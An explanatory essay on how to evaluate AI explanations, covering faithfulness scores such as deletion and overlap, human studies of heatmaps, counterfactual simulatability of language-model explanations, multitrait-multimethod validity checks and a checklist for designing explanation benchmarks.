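*Deletion* scores are based on the idea that an output should change when the features behind it are removed. Researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as important, usually by replacing each with a neutral value, such as a black pixel or an average income. They then record how far the AI system's score for its original output falls. A larger fall suggests a more faithful explanation. Many versions remove features one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the results.

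*Overlap* scores compare the marked features with a known answer. A common one, intersection over union, divides the number of features that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either.

In this invented example, the loan classifier gives an application a rejection score of 0.90. Loan officers say the good reasons to reject it are late payments and existing debt, and the researcher uses their list as the known answer. But the classifier also relies heavily on the applicant's postcode.

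| Explanation | Features marked | Rejection score without them | Fall (deletion) | Overlap with the officers' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | late payments, debt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| B | late payments, postcode | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 of 3, or 33% |

B scores higher on deletion and is more faithful. The bank would want to see it, because rejecting people for their postcode may be unfair. A scores higher on overlap because it matches what loan officers expect. The overlap score here measures *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people.

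Overlap can measure faithfulness if researchers know what the system relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a way to ensure this. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. A classifier trained on the reviews got over 97 percent right, and it must have relied on these words because nothing else could reveal the label. A faithful explanation would have put nearly all the weight on them, but attention scores, which show how strongly a model weights each word as it processes a text, gave them only 8.6 percent. These words made up 7.9 percent of the text, so attention did barely better than marking words at random. The drawback is that planted rules are much simpler than what most classifiers learn.

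Deletion works on any classifier, but it has problems. Suppose a classifier rejects everyone who has either late payments or high debt. If an applicant has both, removing the late payments alone changes nothing, so an explanation that marks only the late payments gets no credit, although they were enough to cause the rejection. Blacking out parts of an image also makes it unlike the training images, so the classifier's score may fall because of the black patches themselves. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the classifier after each removal, but they are then testing a different classifier.

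### Faithfulness scores that disagree

In 2023, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared several faithfulness scores on classifiers that work with tables of data, as a loan classifier does. The scores disagreed, which left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

Researchers have since found similar disagreement for explanations that language models write about their own answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to such explanations. On one set of questions, the tests disagreed on 36 to 54 percent of the explanations, depending on the model. One test was more lenient, but this cannot explain all of the disagreement. For each model, an average of 104 explanations passed only the lenient test, and 46 passed only the strict one.

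Such conflicts can arise without any random error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a system with four input features and a score of 20. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They then compared three explanations using three published faithfulness scores:

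| Explanation | Two features ranked highest | Mismatch with the single-feature effects (lower is better) | Fall when only those two features remain (lower is better) | Fall when those two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Y | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Z | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score is highest for a different explanation, which can happen because a feature's effect depends on which other features are present. The first feature matters most when all the others are present, but the first and second features alone give a score of only 1.

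Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that an explanation's purpose must determine which score to use. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant who wants to do better next time might need reasons whose removal would change the result, while a regulator might ask whether the stated reasons were enough for a rejection. The same explanation may serve the applicant well and the regulator badly.

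Random error can add to the problem. Shanklin and colleagues report that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for heatmaps and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Benchmarks that use different faithfulness scores may therefore rank different explanation methods first.

### Three heatmaps and three verdicts

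*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared computed scores, ratings and tests of ability in one study. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw one of three kinds of heatmap for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, LIME picks out separate patches, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges.

For each of 12 classes of image, participants saw three images with heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of images in the class the classifier got right, then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more images. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers also computed seven scores for the heatmaps, including deletion, overlap with boxes drawn around the objects, and how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

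| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which it came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Neither satisfaction ratings nor trust differed significantly between the three methods. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than both other methods, and to better predictions about single images than LIME. Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores. A designer could therefore have chosen Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, or decided that the choice doesn't matter, depending on the type of measure they used.

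Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may come from how it was displayed. Its colours lay over the original image, while people using Guided Backpropagation had to match the traced edges to a separate picture. Counting wins is also a crude way to combine scores, because the result depends on which scores a researcher includes.

Kares and colleagues may also have interpreted one of the seven scores backwards. Two of the scores measure how concise a heatmap is, but they rank the three methods in opposite orders. The researchers treat a low "sparseness" score as good, but in the software they used, sparseness is normally a Gini index, which is higher when a heatmap concentrates on fewer pixels. If they misread it, Guided Backpropagation did best on five of the seven scores, and the conflict with people's performance is slightly larger.

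Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better accuracy estimates for classes whose heatmaps scored well. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a significant relationship, but only five in the expected direction. Deletion and overlap did best, each with two significant results in the expected direction and none in the opposite direction.

These relationships are less certain than they look because they rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If the classifier's accuracy on one class was easy to guess, any score that was unusually high for that class could appear to help people. This might explain why so many results were significant but conflicted with each other.

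### Does deletion predict who learns?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 people and six methods for making heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new images. The researchers hid the heatmaps during the predictions, because a heatmap can give away the label without helping anyone understand the classifier. They divided participants' accuracy by the accuracy of a group that had never seen heatmaps, so a result of 1 means no benefit.

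In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow. Grad-CAM helped most, at 1.34, and Saliency, a simple method, was among the worst, at 1.06. In the second task, which used leaves from two plant families, Saliency was among the best, at 1.13, and Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not significantly better than no heatmap. In the third task, which used two fox species that the classifier often confused, no method helped.

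Deletion scores did not explain this pattern. The least useful methods in the first two tasks were among the most faithful by deletion score, and Colin and colleagues describe the overall relationship as weak and possibly negative. But each task compared only six methods. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful relationship.

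The weak result may reflect a problem with deletion more than with faithfulness. When Baer and colleagues deliberately made explanations less faithful, people became worse at predicting the system. Colin and colleagues also point out that some methods create heatmaps by blanking out parts of the image, which gives them an advantage on any score computed the same way.

They found a stronger relationship with how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A heatmap can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. If both species have similar ears, even a perfectly faithful heatmap may help little. This is a plausible explanation for the fox task, though the three tasks differed in many other ways.

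Colin and colleagues estimate that their test costs about $50 per method and task. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave people out of a benchmark of a few methods, though it could be a good one for a developer who wants to compare thousands of variants.

### Does overlap predict good decisions?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared overlap with people's decisions. They showed 320 people images, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar images from the training data.

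On everyday objects, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps got 72.6 percent right, while those shown only the classifier's confidence got 72.4 percent. People shown heatmaps from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier got 72.1 percent, and those shown similar images got 76.1 percent. A test of decisions may therefore fail to distinguish a heatmap that reflects the classifier from one that is unrelated to it.

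The researchers then correlated people's accuracy on each image with three scores for how well the heatmap overlaps with a box drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of images, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Noise probably explains part of this. Only about two people saw each image with each type of explanation, so accuracy on a single image depended heavily on luck. If this per-image accuracy had a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.40.

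A bigger limitation is that the analysis used only images the classifier had labelled correctly, so a person who accepted every label would have been right every time. The low correlations therefore can't show whether heatmaps with more overlap help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

### Overlap scores and ratings

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems that use Wikipedia articles to answer questions and select sentences to support their answers. A public leaderboard ranks these systems partly by how well their sentences match the ones people chose.

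One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The list contains two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and one giving the desert's area. A system gave the right answer but selected the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half the sentences it selected were on the list, and it found half the list, so its overlap score (called F1) was 0.5. It would also have scored 0.5 if it had selected the sentence with the area instead of the one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari, although readers could then have seen where the number came from.

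Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or random sentences. Most of the Kendall correlations between the automatic scores and people's ratings were below 0.5. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than ordinary ones, so the strongest may be less weak than they look. But including systems with random output makes the systems differ more, which tends to raise correlations.

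The leaderboard's main score also became less informative over time. Its correlation with ratings was moderate among early systems but around zero or below among later ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximise it. They may be right, but the later systems may simply have been about equally good. That would have shrunk the differences that a correlation depends on, even if nobody had built a system to maximise the score. With only ten real systems spread over several years, the data can't separate the two explanations.

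Even a computed score that agreed closely with one of these human measures would inherit its weaknesses:

| Study | Human measure | What could improve the result without any understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Kares and colleagues | estimating the classifier's accuracy | giving a typical percentage for every class |
| Colin and colleagues | predicting its label | in the leaf task, already knowing the plants |
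| Nguyen and colleagues | judging whether its label is right | recognising the object or breed |
| Schuff and colleagues | mostly ratings of the explanation | liking how the explanation reads |

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Researchers can't always compare a language model's worded explanation of its answer with a list of features, but they can test its *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well it helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, the explanation was misleading.

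*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures two properties of a model's explanations of its answers. *Precision* is the share of readers' inferences that match the model's real answers, and *generality* reflects how wide a range of questions readers can make inferences about. If a reader can infer an answer to eight of ten altered questions and six of those inferences are correct, precision is 75 percent. The explanation "Eagles can fly because they are eagles" has high precision because it will rarely lead to a wrong inference, but it has low generality because readers can't use it to infer anything about other birds.

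The paper reports that language models' explanations had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. People's approval of an explanation was therefore a poor guide to whether it helped them predict the model's behavior. A developer who trained a model to write explanations that people like could make the explanations more convincing without making them more informative.

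Readers can also predict many answers without any explanation. Most people would guess that a good language model will say penguins can't fly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, and credits the explanation only for the improvement. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then sees the explanation as well. A reader might predict correctly at first, then switch to a wrong prediction after reading that all birds can fly. Without the first prediction, the test would record the error but not show that the explanation caused it.

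### Language models as readers and judges

The reader in such a test can be another language model. This makes the test much cheaper, but a language model may read differently from a person. It can take in a long explanation without getting bored, and it may predict another model's answers well just because both were trained on similar text. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation helps account for the similar training, but not for its greater tolerance of long explanations. The study by Bhambri and colleagues suggests that an explanation that helps a language model may be of little use to a person.

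Researchers can also ask a language model to judge an explanation, for instance by rating its clarity from 1 to 5. If they check these ratings only against people's ratings, they can show only that the judge predicts what people say they like. Such a judge would share people's bias towards fluent text. To show that a judge can recognise explanations that improve understanding, researchers would have to compare its ratings with people's test results.

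### Simulated participants

A language model could also simulate a whole group of participants. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tried this with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, none of which involved understanding code. The researchers started from the 95 papers in the survey by Wyrich and colleagues, but only nine studies had usable data. They measured how much probability Centaur and the original Llama assigned to each response participants actually gave.

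Their score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 1.63 and Llama 1.85, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 20 and 16 percent. Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies and slightly worse in one. The overall difference was small (0.17 standard deviations).

Centaur's advantage over Llama came partly from its use of the code and the task description. The advantage shrank when the researchers removed either one, and grew when they removed each participant's earlier responses, on which Llama depended more. This suggests that Centaur had learned to do more than imitate a participant's earlier answers.

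However, more than half of the roughly 25,500 responses were ratings, mostly of how readable code snippets were, so the overall result reflects people's opinions at least as much as their understanding. In the largest study, 121 people rated 100 snippets from 1 to 5. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 25 percent to the rating a person chose, compared with 20 percent if it had treated all five ratings as equally likely.

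In the three studies of confusing code patterns, seeing the code also helped Centaur less than it helped Llama. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that such patterns involve mental processes that Centaur's training data cover poorly. This is a serious limitation for a simulated reader, because researchers most need to know where real readers will make mistakes.

Lehmen and colleagues did not try to predict how long people took or their brain and eye signals. They also did not test whether Centaur ranks snippets by difficulty as people do. A benchmark of explanations would need that kind of ranking for explanations that nobody has read yet, so the model would have no earlier responses to draw on.

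## How to design a benchmark when measures disagree

A benchmark of explanation quality compares several ways of explaining the same AI system and ranks them. Ratings, prediction tests, decision tests and computed scores can each rank a different explanation first, so the choice of measure partly determines the result. Designers have to choose a measure before this disagreement is resolved, but they can first decide what the benchmark is for, and they can check the measure before they look at the ranking.

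### Start with the claim

Suppose a bank wants to know which of two explanations of its loan classifier is better. "Better" could mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test:

| Claim | A test close to the claim | A tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers can predict the classifier's failures | They see new applications and say where the classifier will be wrong | Forward simulation, which a person can pass without knowing which outputs are wrong |
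| Rejected applicants can contest a decision | They get a rejection based on a planted mistake, such as a late payment that never happened, and have to find grounds for appeal | A rating of how clear the explanation is |
| Loan officers work faster | Average time per application, with a limit on how far the error rate may rise | Time alone, which rewards skimming |

Many benchmark designers don't define what they want to measure, or define it only vaguely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78 percent included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues recommend a definition that is precise enough to test and states what the benchmark leaves out.

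The purpose also affects which qualities of an explanation matter. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 members of the public to rate the importance of 12 qualities on a five-point scale. For finding out what a system can do, they rated ease of understanding at 4.24 and coverage of everything the system uses at 3.45. For auditing a system, the order reversed, with ease at 3.60 and coverage at 4.28. The type of application, such as lending or medical diagnosis, made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but there were only about seven experts per application, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

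The survey collects opinions about what would help, which can be wrong, but it is still a good reason not to use one test for every purpose. For example, Liao and colleagues note that people who use an AI system's advice need to know when its output is uncertain, and forward simulation doesn't test this. They suggest asking people directly whether a given output is uncertain and comparing their answers with the truth.

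### Check that the test can separate the methods

The next step is a pilot study to find out whether the test is precise enough for the claim it has to support. A bank certifying individual loan officers needs a reliable score for each person, while a benchmark comparing two explanations needs only a precise estimate of the average difference between them.

For two separate groups, this rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference:

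people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of people's scores ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, accuracy among people who saw fully faithful explanations had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that spread, a researcher would need about 90 people per explanation to detect a 10-point difference and about 370 to detect a 5-point difference. The experiment had about 50 people per group. Asking each person more questions helps only a little once most of the spread comes from real differences between people. Showing each person both explanations, on different cases, removes many of those differences from the comparison, but what people learn from the first explanation may help them with the second.

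The cases are a sample too, so a result from 12 applications may not hold for the next 12, however many people took the test. Bean and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some of their questions from whatever data were easily available. A bank could instead sample real applications at random and add extra ones from the rare groups where the classifier fails. If the benchmark uses only one classifier, its ranking of explanations may not hold for others.

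Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell whether one method scored higher than another because it is better or by chance.

Small details of the set-up can also change a ranking. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with published ones for the same models. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others that required models to write their own answers in an exact format. The published tests had probably lowered the correlation on those four by showing the models sample answers first. These figures are rough because only three models were in both sets of rankings, but Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks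 because of them. They dropped four more on which the best model barely outscored the median one.

### Crossing constructs with methods

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers can use a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. They measure at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and correlate every pair of scores.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the technique in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* because a score always reflects both what a test measures and how the test measures it. Someone who tends to tick high numbers will score high on any questionnaire. Two questionnaires may therefore correlate because they measure related things or merely because both are questionnaires.

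In one of their examples, which uses data from 1934, classmates rated each schoolchild's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest. The matrix suggests that classmates mostly had one overall opinion of each child. The word-association test was also very unreliable, which accounts for some of the low agreement.

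A designer could build a small matrix for AI explanations from understanding and satisfaction, each measured by questionnaire and by behaviour:

- *Understanding, questionnaire*: people rate how well they understand the classifier.
- *Understanding, behaviour*: people predict its outputs.
- *Satisfaction, questionnaire*: people rate how satisfied they are with the explanations.
- *Satisfaction, behaviour*: the researcher counts how often people open an explanation when they don't have to.

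The figures below are invented. Each correlation is across 200 people, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Understanding, questionnaire | Satisfaction, questionnaire | Understanding, behaviour | Satisfaction, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Understanding, behaviour | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
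| Satisfaction, behaviour | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske's method starts with the correlations between two measures of the same construct, which are 0.25 for understanding and 0.40 for satisfaction. Both are clearly above zero, so the measures have some convergent validity.

These two figures should also be higher than 0.22 and 0.20, the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. The satisfaction correlation meets this requirement. The understanding correlation, 0.25, is higher than both, but its gap from 0.22 is far smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.13 for each correlation with 200 people.

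In the next, stricter comparison, two measures of the same construct should agree more than two measures of different constructs that share a method. But the two questionnaires correlate at 0.70, well above the same-construct correlations of 0.25 and 0.40. Correcting for unreliability raises 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.70 to 0.81, which leaves the gap about as wide, so noise doesn't explain it. The questionnaires seem to measure mostly one general impression, as they did in Naveed and colleagues' study of fake reviews.

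Campbell and Fiske's last criterion is that the constructs should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method researchers use. If understanding correlates more strongly with trust than with satisfaction when all three are measured by questionnaire, it should also do so when all three are measured through behaviour. Checking this requires at least three constructs.

Given these results, the designer should measure understanding with the prediction test and label the questionnaire score "perceived understanding". Another option is to treat perceived understanding as a separate construct and add a second measure of it. Campbell and Fiske accept that what counts as a construct and what counts as a method depends on the researcher's purpose.

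In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in the original technique. Raw correlations mix real relationships with random error, and Campbell and Fiske gave no formal tests for their comparisons. In the updated version, researchers ask several questions for each combination of construct and method, estimate the correlations with random error removed, and test whether one group of correlations is higher than another. Marsh and colleagues demonstrate this on data from 18,047 school students. The same tests would often be inconclusive in a study of explanations with 200 people, but asking several questions for each combination is worthwhile at any sample size.

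To find out whether two measures rank *explanations* in the same order, researchers need a matrix in which each data point is an explanation.

### A matrix for explanations of language models

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a matrix of this kind in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. Concept-based explanations describe patterns inside an AI system. One pattern they found in a small language model responded to words such as "north", "west" and "eastern", so a person might call it "compass directions". They took 100 patterns from each of two extraction methods.

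They wanted to measure two constructs, faithfulness and readability. To measure faithfulness, they altered or removed a pattern inside the model and recorded how much the model's output changed. Readability is how easily people can see what a pattern is about. Most of their readability scores estimate this from the similarity in meaning between the words linked to the pattern. One score instead came from a language model, which described the pattern and then predicted from that description where it would be active.

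Li and colleagues first dropped four measures whose reliability was below 0.9. The language model's score changed too much when they repeated the scoring, and the other three varied too much from one batch of text to another. That left six measures of faithfulness and four of readability.

| Pairs of measures | Correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|
| Two measures of faithfulness | about 0.5 on average |
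| One of faithfulness and one of readability | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| Readability of the words that trigger a pattern and of the words it promotes | below 0.15 |

The first two rows show what Campbell and Fiske would hope to see. An average Kendall correlation of 0.5 is fairly strong, comparable to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7. The last row suggests that readability is two constructs, one for the words a pattern responds to and one for the words it promotes. A pattern can respond to a coherent set of words and still promote unrelated ones.

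However, the matrix leaves out the hardest comparison, between the two constructs measured by the same method. Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering the model and readability by comparing words, so the two sets of scores might have had little in common simply because the methods differed. Faithfulness measures agreed more when they altered the model in the same way, which is some sign that the method matters.

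The strict reliability rule also excluded a language-model score that matched human ratings slightly better than any measure that passed. Its correlation with three people's readability ratings of the triggering words was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the best measure that passed. Li and colleagues could have kept the score by averaging several runs, but at about a dollar per pattern per run, this would soon become expensive. Designers should work out what it would cost to make a noisy measure reliable before they discard it. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, because nobody tested whether the raters understood the patterns.

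### What AI benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues applied the same logic to language model benchmarks. They grouped 48 usable benchmarks by what their creators said they measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of 53 models.

Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so the two kinds may not be measuring different things. But safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently.

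In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a topic did. Format and topic are hard to separate here, because language models graded many of the refusal benchmarks. But one refusal benchmark used multiple-choice questions, and its ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests.

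BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A model might read that Maria and John go to the gym together and have to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons carelessly. The correlation between accuracy on BBQ and scores on reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Designers of explanation tests can run a similar check. If scores on a loan prediction test correlate more closely with participants' knowledge of lending than with their scores on other tests of how well they understand the classifier, the test may mostly measure knowledge of lending.

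High correlations can also mislead. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflects model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Attention could have the same effect in studies with people, because participants who concentrate will do better on every test.

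Some matrices do give good results. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a study of how to teach students to work with AI, used three automated graders to score three skills. The average correlation was 0.49 for the same skill across graders, 0.08 for different skills with the same grader, and 0.06 for different skills with different graders, so the skills are clearly distinct. The 0.49 is weaker evidence that the scores are valid, because automated graders are similar methods. Campbell and Fiske see agreement between similar methods as closer to reliability, and look for validity in agreement between very different methods.

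### One score or a profile

After these checks, a designer may have several sound scores that still favour different explanations. In this invented example, method A scores 0.70 on prediction and 0.40 on ratings, and method B scores 0.55 and 0.80. (The ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.) A combined score depends on how much weight each part gets:

| Weight on prediction and on rating | Method A | Method B | Winner |
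|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.55 | 0.675 | B |
| 60% and 40% | 0.58 | 0.65 | B |
| 80% and 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |

A wins if prediction gets more than about 73 percent of the weight.

The choice of scale can change which explanation wins, just as the weights can. If the classifier has two equally common outputs, guessing gives a prediction score of 0.50. A designer might reasonably rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A's prediction score then becomes 0.40 and B's becomes 0.10. At weights of 60 and 40 percent, A now beats B by 0.40 to 0.38, so the winner changes even though the weights and the data are the same.

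Whether it makes sense to average scores depends on how the parts relate to the whole. In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the scores. Several thermometers in one room agree because the same temperature affects all of them, and their average is better than any single reading. In a *formative* model, the parts make up the construct. Doctors score newborns on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add up the points to get the Apgar score. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score as a measure whose parts need not correlate.

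*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) suggests telling reflective measures from formative ones by asking which way causation runs between the concept and its parts, whether the parts are interchangeable, whether they rise and fall together, and how they relate to other things. Twenty questions that ask people to predict the loan classifier's decisions are reflective, because people who understand the classifier tend to get more of them right, and dropping one question changes little. Prediction, satisfaction and speed are formative parts of "explanation quality", because dropping speed changes what the index means.

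Averaging reflective scores is justified because it cancels random error, and the correlations between the scores are evidence that they belong together. Correlations can't be used to decide what to include in a formative index. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, describes a formative construct as a weighted score of its parts, and somebody has to choose those weights. Giving ratings half the weight means deciding that pleasing users is worth as much as informing them, a value judgement that a bank, a regulator and a rejected applicant may each make differently.

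Data can help set the weights if everyone agrees on the outcome that matters. A bank that cares only about catching the classifier's errors could record how many its officers catch over several months and choose the weights that best predict that number. But the goal is still a choice, and with those records, the bank could rank the explanations by errors caught without using the index.

Combining negatively correlated measures into one score causes particular trouble. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a composite of three benchmarks of how language models refuse requests. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on another, and the average correlation between benchmarks was −0.18. After the researchers reversed one of the scores, the three formed a coherent measure of how strict a model is. That measure is useful to someone who wants to know about strictness,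 but not to a customer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, because refusing either kind now raises the score. This customer should look at the scores for harmful and harmless requests separately.

A *profile* reports each score separately. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex phenomenon separately, though they accept that combining several measures of the same thing can help when none is good enough alone. If one explanation is best on every score, a profile is enough to choose it. Otherwise, readers have to decide which scores matter most to them, and a company can advertise whichever score suits it.

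For explanations, a profile with one main score that the designer names in advance seems the best default. Designers who also want a single number can publish it next to the profile, along with the weight at which the winner changes. In the example, a reader who knows that A wins when the weight is above 73 percent can decide without trusting the designer's weights.

### A standard test, several tests or a test for each use

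Researchers disagree about how far benchmarks should share the same measures.

One proposal is to adopt a single standard measure, which would make studies easy to compare. Arvan and colleagues come close to this for code by recommending that researchers time people as they predict a program's output. Researchers could also save money by recruiting students instead of professionals, because students' times matched the judgement of professional engineers. Arvan and colleagues add that studies which record only accuracy may miss differences in how hard code is to understand.

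If every study used the same standard measure, they would all miss the same problems, such as code that people misread quickly and confidently. Tool makers would also start designing for that measure. And the evidence comes from only eight short pieces of code. Nobody has done even that much for AI explanations, so a standard measure would be premature.

Another proposal is to use several measures in every study. This would reveal disagreements and gradually supply the correlations that are now missing. But each extra test takes up participants' time and can affect the next one, as when people lower their self-ratings after a hard quiz. Extra measures also produce more false positives. With five unrelated measures and the usual significance threshold, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is about 23 percent. Reporting only that one would mislead readers, so researchers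 should choose the main measure in advance.

A third view is that results apply only to the setting researchers tested. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) point to a literature full of contradictory findings and blame much of this on neglect of context. They recommend testing explanations with the people, task and conditions of the intended use. A bank that did this would get the best evidence about its own loan officers, but this is also the most expensive option, the test is hard to repeat when something changes, and other banks could learn little from it.

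To keep costs down, Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately. Researchers would use computed scores to check the algorithm that produces the explanation, and studies with people to test how it is presented. They could then build a library of tested parts. Testing the presentation separately is useful because even an accurate explanation can mislead people. A decision tree, for example, shows exactly how a system decides, but the diagram can lead people to assume that the feature at the top is the most important.

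The proposal is less convincing where it lets designers skip tests with people. Sokol and Vogt suggest that new algorithms for counterfactual explanations need only technical checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That is hard to reconcile with their own view that such results often don't carry over to new settings. A system can also work poorly even when its parts are good, since many of Baer's participants scored close to chance even with fully faithful explanations. Sokol and Vogt also want tests of complete systems, and those seem essential.

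In *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (2024), Wyrich and Apel argue against looking for a single correct study design, because validity is a matter of degree and improving one kind often weakens another. They want researchers to collect evidence on which suspected problems change results, and to design studies with those problems in mind.

The three proposals suit different situations. A bank about to introduce AI explanations should test them in its own setting. A public benchmark can't cover every user's setting, so its designers should choose one main measure for each claim and one or two very different measures to check it against. If the main measure keeps agreeing with the others across many systems and groups of people, researchers could reasonably make it the standard and drop the rest.

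### A reporting checklist

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect a clear link between each metric and the construct it stands for, and not to accept a benchmark as valid because it is popular. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers publish a completed checklist with a reason for every item they skipped. For a benchmark of AI explanations, a short version could ask for:

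1. The claim the benchmark supports, the users it applies to, and what it leaves out.
2. The main measure, with its task and scoring rule, and confirmation that the designer chose it before seeing the results.
3. The number of people, cases, AI systems and explanation methods, how the designer selected them, and the smallest difference the study could detect.
4. The scores people would get by guessing, by always agreeing with the system, and without any explanation.
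5. The reliability of each score, for people or for explanations, depending on which the benchmark compares.
6. Every method's score on every measure, with a margin of error.
7. The correlations between the measures and what each data point stands for, including at least one measure of a different construct.
8. For any combined score, the scales, the weights, and the weight at which the winner changes.
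9. The most common mistakes people made, and whether they came from the explanation, the question or a lack of background knowledge.
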